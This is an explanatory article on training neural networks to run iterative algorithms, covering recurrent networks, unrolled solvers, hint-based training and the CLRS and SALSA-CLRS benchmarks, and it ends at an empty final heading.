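# Training neural networks to run iterative algorithms, and checking what they learned

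## What it means for a network to learn an iterative algorithm

An iterative algorithm repeatedly applies the same update to a state until a stopping rule is met. Long addition works this way, one column at a time, and so do most methods for finding routes, sorting lists and solving equations. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes to fit examples. Since about 2014, researchers have tried to train networks to solve problems by repeating a learned step. They hope that a step learned on small problems will solve large ones if it is repeated more times. Part of this work is called neural algorithmic reasoning.

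Let x be the problem and sₜ the state after t steps. An iterative algorithm creates an initial state s₀ from x, computes sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, x) repeatedly until a stopping rule is met, and reads the answer from the final state. The update F is the same at every step and for every problem size, so a few lines of code can handle an input of any length. A network that works by repetition has counterparts to the setup, update, stopping rule and readout.

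| In the algorithm | In the network |
|---|---|
| Setting up the first state | Encoder: layers that turn the problem into numbers |
| State | Hidden state: the vector of numbers that passes from one step to the next |
| Update | Recurrent block: a group of layers that runs again and again with the same weights |
| Stopping rule | Number of steps, which the user sets or a further rule chooses |
| Reading off the answer | Output layer |

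*Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) writes such a network as h(rᵐ(p(x))), where p encodes the problem, the recurrent block r runs m times, and h produces the answer. Because m is not one of the weights, anyone can raise it after training without changing the rest of the network. In this basic form, which Schwarzschild calls a deep thinking network, the block receives only the previous hidden state. Input recall also gives the block the original problem at every step, which restores the x in F(sₜ, x). A looped transformer applies the same idea to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An ordinary feed-forward network passes its data once through a stack of layers with separate weights, so the number of layers (its depth) fixes the number of steps.

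### Two small examples

Running parity is, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1 0 1 1, the running totals are 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is 1 1 0 1. A program can compute this by keeping a single bit and flipping it at each 1. Networks usually hold the whole string at once, with a few numbers for each position, so the procedure can be restated as a rule applied to all positions at every step. The leftmost position copies its own bit. Once its left neighbour has an answer, every other position copies that answer if its own bit is 0 and takes the opposite if its own bit is 1. The successive states are 1 · · ·, then 1 1 · ·, then 1 1 0 ·, then 1 1 0 1. A string of n bits takes n steps.

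A quicker method combines each bit with the one directly to its left (equal bits give 0, different bits give 1), then combines each result with the result two places to the left, then four places, and so on. It turns 1 0 1 1 into 1 1 1 0 and then 1 1 0 1, in two steps instead of four. A string of 1,000 bits needs ten steps. This method gives the same answers as the slower one but goes through different intermediate states.

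Breadth-first search finds every node in a graph that can be reached from a source node by following edges. At each step, every node that neighbours a reached node becomes reached. Suppose edges run from A to B, from A to C, from B to D and from D to E. Starting from A, the reached set grows from {A} to {A, B, C}, then {A, B, C, D}, then {A, B, C, D, E}. If each node stores 1 for reached and 0 for not reached, the update replaces every node's number with the largest among its own and its neighbours'. One layer of a graph neural network works in a very similar way, with each node gathering messages from its neighbours and updating its own vector. A maze is also a graph, with open cells as nodes, so the same search solves it.

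Both procedures end in a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Another step of parity on 1 1 0 1 gives 1 1 0 1 again, and another step of the search adds no node. A program can therefore stop as soon as a step changes nothing, and extra steps do no harm. A trained block may not reach a fixed point. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) shows a maze network whose output matched the correct path for two iterations and then got a few pixels wrong. Losing accuracy by running more steps than a problem needs is called overthinking.

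### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

Suppose each layer moves information by one hop. After k layers, the output at a node depends only on nodes within k hops of it, a region that the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the node's receptive field. If a node v is at the end of a chain and the source is k + 1 hops away, the right answer at v is "reached". Erasing the source mark changes the right answer to "not reached" but changes nothing within k hops of v. The network must therefore give the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. It fails on parity for the same reason, since flipping the first bit flips every answer after it, including those more than k positions away.

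A network needs as many layers as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes, for every node to receive information from the whole graph. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019) argues that this many layers is also enough in principle, because if nodes pass on everything they hold, each node's state then contains the entire graph. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) reports that, for shortest-path distances, the error of the best prediction from within radius k drops only once k reaches the diameter. A shallow network can still do well if a small window of the input is enough to infer the rest, because nodes then don't need information from farther away.

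A fixed network can still solve problems of one fixed size. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm written as a circuit of elementary operations can be converted into a network whose size depends on the circuit. For shortest paths between all pairs of k nodes, the circuit's depth grows in proportion to k, so a larger graph needs a deeper network with more weights. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

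Repeating one block removes the fixed limit on the number of steps, so a network can run more steps on larger problems with the same weights. But enough reach does not guarantee that a network will generalize to larger problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers on 32-bit parity strings. All had ample reach for 40-bit strings, but the best score on them was 53%. Recurrent networks with extra iterations got more than 90% of longer strings right. On mazes, *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) found that accuracy kept rising with depth even after the receptive field covered the whole maze. In *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026), two ten-layer networks trained on distances of up to 5 hops were off by about 3 hops at distance 8, although ten layers can span that distance. A recurrent network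 stayed accurate. The paper attributes the failure to the distances missing from training, not to depth.

Repeating a block does not guarantee success either. The argument from reach proves that a fixed stack of local layers must eventually fail, but it leaves open whether a repeated block will succeed. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* reports that when trained on shortest-path distances, every scheme it compared broke down on large graphs, with error growing between tenfold and a thousandfold from 1,000 nodes to 20,000.

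### Training, and testing beyond it

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and runs the network on a batch of examples. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and its derivative with respect to each weight shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing that weight would lower the loss. The method adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Because it needs derivatives, the network usually learns a smooth function that only approximates an operation such as "flip the bit", and small errors can build up over many steps of the algorithm.

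To train a network that repeats a procedure, designers unroll it by writing a fixed number of steps as successive layers, so that training can adjust all the steps together. They may compare only the final output with the right answer, or also use hints, which are intermediate states recorded from a reference algorithm and used as extra targets. The training horizon is the largest number of steps, or the hardest problem, used in training.

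Machine learning researchers normally test a network on new examples of the same kind as the training data, but for algorithms this test is too easy. The feed-forward and recurrent parity networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues both scored above 99% on new strings of the training length, and their performance differed only on longer strings. Researchers therefore test out of distribution, on problems from a different range or kind than the training data. Length generalisation means staying correct on problems that need more steps than any in training. The usual statistical theory doesn't guarantee this, because it bounds the error on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the training data, as Price, Zaremba and Sutskever point out in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016).

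### Early history and motives

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a network to a bank of memory cells and made reading and writing smooth operations, so that gradient descent could train the whole system. After training on copying sequences of up to 20 items, it copied sequences of up to 120 items with few mistakes. A year later Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, dropped the separate memory and ran one small convolutional block n times on an input of length n. Their best models learned binary addition and multiplication from numbers of up to 20 bits and made no errors in tests at up to 2,000 bits, although usually only a few of the 729 models in each search did this well. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT on satisfiability, the problem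 of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The training formulas had at most 40 variables, and the only training signal was one bit per problem, yes or no, after 26 steps. On satisfiable formulas of 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10% with 26 steps and 25% with four times as many. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, trained a descendant of NeuroSAT on 40-variable formulas. It solved 79% of satisfiable problems of that size and 3% of those with 400 variables.

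Ordinary programs already do nearly all of this, and do it exactly. The practical reason to train a network anyway is to handle raw input. A shortest-path program needs one number per road, so someone must first reduce traffic, weather and road works to that number. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) treats this compression as a basic bottleneck of classical algorithms. A network can keep a richer description in its hidden state and still work step by step, which would make it useful as a component of a larger system. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) mentions planning and program synthesis as uses. Experiments on clean bit strings do not test whether networks can handle raw input in this way.

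Training might also find procedures that nobody has written. Selsam and colleagues ran NeuroSAT on 4,888 satisfiable formulas encoding graph puzzles, a kind of problem absent from its training, and recovered solutions to 85% of them. Survey propagation, the standard hand-written message-passing method, solved none on its own. They concluded that the network had learned a qualitatively different algorithm. Mojžíšek and colleagues later looked inside related networks and found a process much like a known family of methods, which replace true and false with continuous values and adjust them to satisfy as many clauses as possible. So although no one had supplied the procedure, it was probably less novel mathematically. Selsam and colleagues called NeuroSAT vastly less reliable than existing solvers and saw no obvious path to beating them.

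Much of the work in this field has a scientific motive. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, grant that insertion sort needs no neural replacement. They use it as a controlled setting, where the experimenter can set the difficulty, generate as many problems as needed, and know the correct state at every step. Few other reasoning tasks allow this.

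### Three separate claims

People who say a network has learned an algorithm may mean that its answers are right, that they stay right on runs longer than those in training, or that its steps are the intended ones. In practice, some networks meet only one or two of these criteria.

Correct answers at the training size are the easiest to get and to check, but a network could produce them with almost any internal procedure. The very deep feed-forward parity networks all fitted their 32-bit training strings well, yet none got more than 53% of 40-bit strings or 27% of 44-bit strings right.

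Whether a network's answers stay right on longer inputs depends a good deal on whether the longest chain of dependent steps grows too, and the length of that chain is what tests an iterative procedure. In addition problems, the chain is a carry. Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs to add, and the models got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in training. But the chance that a carry runs through k positions in a random binary sum is 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests almost never contain a carry of more than about 20. Most of the models failed on sums built to contain one. Adding long carries to the training data, which used 20-digit numbers, helped little, as the resulting models could usually handle a carry of 20 but not one of 30.

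A network executes an algorithm faithfully if it computes the intended intermediate states in the intended order and reaches the right answer. The quick method for parity is correct at every length, but it is not faithful if the intended algorithm goes left to right. A shortcut reaches the right answer by skipping the intended steps, and may fail on other inputs. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found signs of a shortcut in a standard network trained on recorded insertion-sort steps. They applied its output layer to the hidden states partway through a run. For 32 of 64 sequences, the answer was already in sorted order at step 4, while the reference algorithm never finished before step 14. This is good evidence that the network was not following insertion sort, although the test uses the output layer where it does not normally operate and does not identify what the network was doing instead.

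Learning the intended steps does not guarantee correct results on long runs either. Graves and colleagues examined how their copying network used its memory and could summarise its behaviour as a short program, much like one a person would write. The program stores each item in the next memory cell, returns to the start, and reads the cells back in order. On a sequence of 120 items, however, the network repeated one item partway through, so every later item came out one place late.

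## Building a known solver into the network as a layer

The surest way to make a network follow the intended steps is to write them in by hand and train only the parts around them. In this hybrid design, a neural module turns the raw input into a well-defined problem, and a known solver runs k steps on it and outputs the answer. For a Sudoku made of digit images, the neural module reads the digits and the solver fills in the empty cells. In *Model-Based Deep Learning*, Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd (2022) place such systems on a spectrum between hand-built solvers, which have few parameters and suit a narrow task, and ordinary networks, which have very many parameters and suit almost any task.

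Chen, Reisinger and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Deep Architectures with Reasoning Layer*, write the system as Algᵏ(E(x, ·)). The neural module turns the input x into an energy E(x, y), which is lower for better candidate answers y. The solver Alg starts from a fixed guess and takes k steps towards the answer with the lowest energy. Derivatives can pass back through those steps, so training on final answers can adjust both the module's weights and the solver's settings, such as its step size.

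### Turning a solver into layers

The method comes from sparse coding, which describes an image patch as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. A standard solver called ISTA repeats the update Z ← h(WX + SZ) until Z stops changing, where X is the patch and Z lists the amount of each pattern. The matrix W measures how well each pattern matches the patch, S corrects for overlap between patterns, and h moves every number towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. ISTA computes W and S from the dictionary.

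*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) unrolled a fixed number of these updates into the layers of a network called LISTA. The layers kept the form of the update, but W, S and the threshold in h were learned by gradient descent to bring the last layer's output as close as possible to the optimal code, computed beforehand with another solver. On patches of 10 by 10 pixels with a dictionary of 100 patterns, an accelerated version of ISTA needed 18 steps to match the error of a single LISTA step. With 400 patterns, it needed 35.

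LISTA is faster than ISTA because it only has to do well on patches like those in its training data, while ISTA must work for any input. Gregor and LeCun warned that LISTA is not guaranteed to reach the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for.

Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) explain in their review, *Algorithm Unrolling*, that the same approach works for other iterative algorithms. The algorithm's parameters become the network's weights. Such networks have far fewer weights than generic ones and usually need less training data. Many later designs gave every layer its own weights, which improves accuracy but leaves no weights for steps beyond the last trained one. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) instead describes a network that learns only the step sizes.

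How closely a trained network follows the original solver depends on which parts training can change. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) points out that a trained unrolled network no longer explicitly solves the optimisation problem it was derived from. *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) reports that the designer's choice of loss function has a major effect on performance, and that the choice of solver can change performance drastically.

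### Two solvers on a simple energy

Chen and colleagues studied how a solver's properties affect the trained system, in a case simple enough for proofs. The energy is ½yᵀQy + bᵀy, a bowl-shaped surface with a single lowest point at y = −Q⁻¹b. The neural module computes the matrix Q from x, while b is part of the input. The bowl's curvature (how sharply it bends) lies between two positive numbers, μ and L, in every direction. A true rule Q* generates the problems, and the training labels are their exact lowest points. The training data does not include Q* itself.

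Gradient descent on this energy repeats y ← y − φ(Qy + b), where φ is the step size. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − φλ. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 9, and φ is 0.2. Then each step multiplies the error by 0.8 in the flat direction and by −0.8 in the steep one. The negative factor means the solver overshoots the answer at every step, but the error shrinks just as fast. After ten steps both errors are about 0.107 of their starting size.

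Nesterov's method adds momentum: after each gradient step, it moves a little further in the direction of its last change. Chen and colleagues compare the two methods on three properties:

- Convergence, Cvg(k), is the largest share of the starting error that can remain after k steps.
- Stability, Stab(k), is the most the output can change per unit of change in Q or b. A larger value means a less stable solver.
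- Sensitivity, Sens(k), is the most the output can change per unit of change in the step size.

The table shows how each property depends on k, without constant factors; c is the smallest step size allowed.

| | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | (1 − φμ)ᵏ | k(1 − √(φμ))ᵏ |
| Stability | 1 − (1 − φμ)ᵏ | 1 − (1 − √(φμ))ᵏ |
| Sensitivity | k(1 − cμ)ᵏ⁻¹ | k³(1 − √(cμ))ᵏ |
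| Largest step size the proofs cover | 2/(μ + L) | 4/(μ + 3L) |

For curvatures 1 and 9, the proofs cover step sizes up to 0.2 for gradient descent and about 0.143 for Nesterov's method. At a step size of 0.1, which is within both limits, the full bounds guarantee that 20 steps reduce the error to about 12% of its starting size with gradient descent and about 3% with Nesterov's method.

### Why faster convergence costs stability

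Along a single direction with curvature q, gradient descent started from zero outputs −(b/q)(1 − (1 − φq)ᵏ) after k steps. A small mistake d in b, whether from the module or the input, moves the output by (d/q)(1 − (1 − φq)ᵏ). The factor 1 − (1 − φq)ᵏ is also the share of the starting error that the solver has removed, so a solver that has removed 89% of its error passes on 89% of the effect that the mistake would have on the exact answer. With no steps, the output is zero for every problem, so the mistake has no effect.

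After the same number of steps, a faster solver's output therefore depends more on the problem it receives. This difference disappears as the number of steps grows, because the faster and slower solvers converge to the same minimum, and errors in the problem then shift both outputs exactly as much as they shift that minimum.

This dependence helps when the module is accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that the average error of the best available model is at most

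(σ/μ²) × (the module's error on Q*) + M × Cvg(k),

where σ measures the spread of b and M is the size of the largest correct answer. The first term comes from posing the wrong problem, and the second from not finishing the right one. More steps or a faster solver reduce only the second term.

### When more solver steps help

A system can fit its training problems and still do worse on new ones. The difference between the two average errors is the generalisation gap. To bound it, Chen and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can match random plus and minus signs. They count only models whose error is already small, because training tends to pick those. Up to constant factors, their bound is

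Stab(k) × [√((M·Cvg(k) + √r)²C₁ + C₂) + C₃ + 4] / √n + Sens(k) × B.

Here n is the number of training problems, r is the error level that defines "small", and B is half the width of the range of step sizes. C₁, C₂ and C₃ grow with the capacity of the neural module.

If the module is much too large, C₂ and C₃ outweigh the convergence term. If it is too small, all three coefficients are small and the constant 4 outweighs that term instead. In both cases the bracket hardly changes with k, so the bound mostly follows Stab(k), which rises with every step. Extra steps then widen the gap, and Nesterov's method widens it faster. With a module of about the right size, the bound behaves roughly like Stab(k) × Cvg(k). For gradient descent, that product peaks when half the error remains and then falls, so a deeper solver layer can improve both the fit and the generalisation. A wider gap does not always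 mean worse answers on new problems, since the training error may fall by more than the gap grows.

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on problems whose true Q* came from a fixed network with three hidden units. They trained a separate model for each value of k and repeated the experiment 20 times. Layers using Nesterov's method fitted the answers more accurately, as the approximation bound implies. The gaps followed the predicted patterns for modules that were too small (0 hidden units), about right (16) and too large (32). The same patterns appeared when they trained networks to remove noise from photographs, with 100 images for training and 300 for testing.

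The theory is less useful for choosing a design in advance. The "about right" module had 16 hidden units although the true rule had three, and a designer could not have predicted that from the bound. The experiments also used a separate model for each k, so they don't test what happens when a trained model runs for longer.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the solver with a generic recurrent block that had to learn its own update. The block fitted the training problems better but generalised worse. It can imitate either method with suitable weights, but it has no worst-case guarantee of converging to the right answer.

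### How a learned step size can break longer runs

In the earlier example of the bowl with curvatures 1 and 9, suppose b is −1 in both directions. The correct answer is then 1 in the flat direction and 1/9 in the steep one, so a solver starting from zero has errors of 1 and 1/9. With a step size of 0.3, each step multiplies the flat error by 0.7 and the steep error by −1.7.

With a step size of 0.3, the total error (the distance from the correct answer) after two steps is 0.59, against 0.64 with a step size of 0.2. Training with k = 2 would therefore favor 0.3. But after ten steps, the steep error at 0.3 has grown about 200-fold, to 22, while the total error at 0.2 is down to 0.11. The larger step does better in a short run because the steep error starts small and has little time to grow.

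Minimising the squared error after k steps on this problem gives the following step sizes.

| Steps in training | Best step size | Growth of the steep error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.210 | 0.89 |

The error in the steep direction grows whenever the step size exceeds 2/9, or about 0.222. A solver trained with four steps or fewer eventually diverges, but training with five is enough to prevent this. The training loss doesn't show the difference because it measures only the error at step k. A step size that is safe on this problem can also fail on a steeper one. At curvature 12, a step size of 0.2 multiplies the error by −1.4 at each step.

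### What recent work guarantees past the trained steps

One remedy is to switch to an ordinary solver after the learned steps. In *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization*, Sambharya and Stellato (2024) let the learned settings vary for a fixed number of steps, then hold them constant within a range where classical theory proves convergence. On convex problems, a classical method with these settings converges from any starting point, so the combined solver converges regardless of what the learned steps did. The guarantee holds for any sufficiently long run, but it comes from the classical phase, so it does not show that the learned steps helped.

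Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, instead guarantee the result after a fixed budget of K steps. They solve a separate optimisation problem to find the worst error the learned settings could leave on any problem in a stated class, and a penalty during training keeps that error near a chosen target. The guarantee covers every problem in the class, including those unlike the training data, but it does not cover step K + 1. Certifying more steps requires solving a larger optimisation problem.

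Their certificate covers the whole sequence of steps, so a single step may make the error worse. This can be useful. For example, if the curvatures are exactly 1 and 9, two steps solve the problem. A step of size 1/9 removes the steep error, and a step of size 1 then removes the flat error. A rule that every step must make progress would exclude this schedule, because a step of size 1 on its own multiplies any steep error by −8.

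Other designs accept such a rule to make long runs safer. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) trains each layer to make progress towards the solution and proves that the layers approach it. The proof relies on the constraints holding with high probability over the training distribution, so it is weaker for unfamiliar problems. *Learning to Evolve for Optimization via Stability-Inducing Neural Unrolling* (2025) proves convergence by assuming that the learned update never pushes two states further apart, and claims no guarantee for arbitrary neural components. *Starter-Iterator Neural Operator* (2026) notes that, without suitable constraints, the learned parameters may not satisfy the original solver's conditions for stability or convergence.

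Training with more solver steps also helps, as in the table above, but the number needed can grow with problem size. In *Neural Compression of Long ADMM Trajectory for Multiparametric Quadratic Program* (2026), a network predicts a starting point and the standard solver ADMM refines it. Accuracy stopped improving at 10 ADMM steps during training for problems with 10 variables, and at 25 for problems with 100, where training with fewer steps was unstable. The paper suggests about one step for every four variables, but only the larger of these two problem sizes fits that rule, so the evidence for it is weak.

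*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that more training steps improve what the best possible model can guarantee, but can also make that model harder to find with a fixed amount of computation. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) explains that the derivatives of a solver's output can get less accurate over the first steps before they improve. Randomly varying the number of steps and the starting point is a precaution that takes less computation, and *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) mentions it as a way to stabilise training.

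Successful training does not prove that the solver will converge when it is used. *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the relationship between the two as poorly understood. Training adjusts the network's weights over many rounds, whereas convergence in use concerns how the answer to a single problem changes over the solver's steps.

### Whether the module poses the right problem

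Building in a solver fixes the form of the steps, but the module may still give it the wrong problem. Training on final answers can encourage this when k is small. Suppose the true curvature is 3 and b is −1, so the correct answer is 1/3. Two steps of size 0.2 on the true problem reach only 0.28. If the module outputs a curvature of 5/3 instead, the same two steps give exactly 1/3. The training error is then zero, but more steps make the answer worse even though the solver is stable, because it converges to 0.6, the solution for a curvature of 5/3.

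Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of compensation in their setting. The mean squared error in Q is at most (L⁴/σ²)(e + M·Cvg(k))², where e is the root-mean-square error of the answers. If the answers are accurate and the solver has nearly converged, Q must be close to Q*. In their experiments, the module's error fell as k grew, although training never used the true Q*. The proof assumes that b varies equally in every direction and independently of x, which ensures that a wrong Q produces errors in some of the answers. The bound is also loose, since L⁴ is 6,561 when L is 9.

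Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) took on a harder test, Sudoku, in *SATNet*. They built a layer around a solver for MAXSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy as many logical clauses as possible. The layer replaces true and false with continuous vectors and updates the unknown ones in turn until they settle. It differentiates through the converged solution instead of unrolling the steps. The clauses are weights, so the layer has to learn the rules of Sudoku from examples.

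After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles given as symbols, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones, against 15.1% for the better of two convolutional networks. It scored the same when Wang and colleagues scrambled the order of the input bits, which is good evidence that it had not relied on the layout of the grid. They then put a digit-reading network in front of the layer and trained the two together on images. This system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. A perfect solver would have solved about 74.7%, because it would need all of a puzzle's roughly 36 given digits to be read correctly, and the digit reader was expected to get each one right 99.2% of the time.

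*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) found that the image experiment had leaked the digits' labels. The loss covered every cell, including the given ones, which the solver layer passes through unchanged, so training gave the digit reader the correct label for each image. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy fell to 0% on image puzzles but stayed at 97.6% on symbolic ones. Even with the leak, eight of ten training runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the network learned to read digits before it began to solve puzzles.

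The solver could learn the rules from symbols, and a network can easily learn to read digits from labels, but training on final answers alone did not teach the digit reader which symbol to send for each image. Chang and colleagues did succeed on a much simpler task, in which the network reads one digit and learns which of ten output symbols goes with it. Accuracy reached 99%, but only after they tuned the optimiser, the architecture and the learning rates of the two parts. Where digit labels are available, they recommend training the digit reader on them directly before connecting it to the solver.

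## Training on the recorded steps of an algorithm

Training on final answers is hard partly because a wrong answer gives little information about which intermediate result was wrong. If a correct program for the task exists, it can provide labels for the intermediate results. The program solves many small problems and saves its state after every step, and a network learns to predict each saved state, or hint, from the one before it. Unlike a solver layer, which has its update built in, this kind of network has to learn the update from examples.

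### One step of the network

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) represents every problem as a graph, so that one kind of network can handle them all. The nodes are list items in sorting problems and characters in string matching. Every node also has a position, a number between 0 and 1 that records the original order and is used to break ties. The hints describe the algorithm's variables on the same graph. In quicksort, for example, they include the left and right pointers (*Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2023).

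The network then repeats three operations for each step of the algorithm:

1. An encoder turns the input and the current hints into vectors for the nodes, the edges and the graph as a whole.
2. A processor, which is the recurrent block, passes messages between nodes and computes a new hidden state for each one. It also receives the hidden states from the previous step.
3. A decoder predicts the next hints from the new hidden states. After the last step, it predicts the output.

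The encoder and decoder are usually simple linear layers, so the processor does most of the work. Training minimises

output loss + Σₜ (hint loss at step t).

The loss for each hint depends on its type. It is squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for yes-or-no marks, categories and pointers to other nodes. Cross-entropy equals −ln p when the network gives probability p to the right value. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022) averages the hint losses over the steps instead of adding them, so that they don't outweigh the output loss on long runs. It also trains a single processor on all 30 of the benchmark's algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each.

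### Breadth-first search on a path of five nodes

Suppose the graph is a path A–B–C–D–E and the search starts from A. The output is a pointer from each node to its parent, the neighbour from which the search reached it. The hint marks the nodes reached so far.

| Step | Hint (A B C D E) | Parent pointer that becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | A to itself |
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 | B to A |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 0 | C to B |
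| 3 | 1 1 1 1 0 | D to C |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 | E to D |

The last hint is the same for every connected graph of five nodes, so the network would learn very little from it alone. The useful information is in the four changes from one row to the next, each of which gives five examples of the search's update rule, one per node.

Suppose that at step 2 the network gives the five nodes probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.01 of being reached. The correct marks are 1 1 1 0 0. The loss is 0.36 for C, 0.22 for D and 0.01 for each of the others, so training mostly pushes C's probability up and D's down.

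### True states or the network's own predictions

During training, the next step can start from the recorded hints, which is called teacher forcing, or from the hints the network has just predicted. Suppose that at step 2 the network correctly marks C but also wrongly marks D. With teacher forcing, step 3 still starts from 1 1 1 0 0, so the mistake affects only the loss at step 2.

Without teacher forcing, step 3 starts from 1 1 1 1 0. The correct rule would now mark E, but E is still unmarked in the recorded hint, so the loss penalises the right update. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as noise that makes the single-step rule harder to learn, especially early in training, when many predictions are wrong.

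A network trained with teacher forcing must use its own predictions as inputs after training, so its inputs can contain mistakes that were absent from its training data. If each step is correct 99% of the time and no mistake is repaired, a 16-step run is entirely correct 85% of the time, and a 64-step run only 53%.

Veličković and colleagues used the true hints half the time because training was unstable without them. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* uses the same mixture. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* drops teacher forcing altogether and gets better results. It feeds back soft predictions instead of hard choices, changes how the weights are initialized, and limits the size of the gradients. The baselines of *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a benchmark with larger graphs, use the predicted hints only to compute the loss, so the hidden state alone carries information from one step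 to the next.

None of these choices guarantees success on larger problems. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) reports that networks trained on breadth-first search could reproduce every training hint and still mark nodes as reached too early on deep, dense graphs.

### Algorithmic alignment

Algorithmic alignment is the idea that a network learns a procedure more easily when its operations resemble the procedure's steps, as message passing resembles breadth-first search. Each part of the network then only has to learn a simple function.

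The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeatedly setting each node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge. A block that takes the minimum over incoming messages has to learn only the addition. A block that adds up its messages must also learn to approximate the minimum, and the approximation may hold only for the numbers of neighbours that appeared in the training data.

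*Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* builds a whole network on this principle. One of its problems is to find the set of elements with the lowest total weight that includes at least one member of every given group. The reference algorithm takes a minimum over the elements of each group, then subtracts a sum from each element's remaining weight. The network has element nodes and group nodes. Group nodes combine incoming messages by taking the minimum, and element nodes combine theirs by adding. The paper proves that some choice of network parameters reproduces the algorithm exactly, but not that training finds them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos cite a 2026 result by Nerem and colleagues that gives conditions under which a trained network does recover Bellman–Ford.

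Alignment also concerns what the hidden state describes. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, so it keeps a distance for every pair and updates it by

Dᵢⱼ ← min(Dᵢⱼ, Dᵢₖ + Dₖⱼ),

where k is a possible stop along the way. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, likewise keep a vector for every pair and update it from the vectors for (i, k) and (k, j), over all k at once. On the Floyd–Warshall task, FloydNet scored 81% with the benchmark's fixed training set. Triplet-GMPNN, the network from *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, scored 49%. The networks differ in other ways too, so alignment may not account for the whole gap. The design is also expensive, because the work per layer grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

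### The CLRS and SALSA-CLRS benchmarks

The CLRS benchmark is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the book and kept 30 algorithms, covering sorting, searching, graphs, strings, geometry and other topics. They left out NP-hard problems, because nobody can reliably compute correct answers for them on large inputs. They also left out tasks with numerical outputs, because scores would depend on how a network represents numbers. The shortest-path tasks therefore ask which edges belong to the paths, and path lengths appear only among the hints. They excluded merge sort because it needs extra memory that does not correspond to any item in the input.

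In the standard test, networks train on problems with at most 16 items and are evaluated on problems with 64. When a problem has several correct answers, the benchmark accepts only the one that favours nodes with earlier positions.

*SALSA-CLRS* covers six graph problems. Its training graphs also have at most 16 nodes, but its test graphs are larger, with up to 1,600 nodes, and come in three types. It usually reports both the share of nodes labeled correctly and the share of graphs in which every node is correct. These scores can differ greatly. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives these results for a pointer graph network (PGN), a common baseline, on shortest paths.

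| Nodes in the graph | Nodes right | Graphs entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.3% | 89.5% |
| 80 | 94.2% | 3.3% |
| 160 | 92.0% | 0% |
| 800 | 87.1% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 84.5% | 0% |

A single wrong pointer can cut off a whole region of the graph, so the second score is a better measure of whether the answer is usable. The CLRS averages below count individual labels, which can make the answers look better than they are.

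### Current scores, with and without hints

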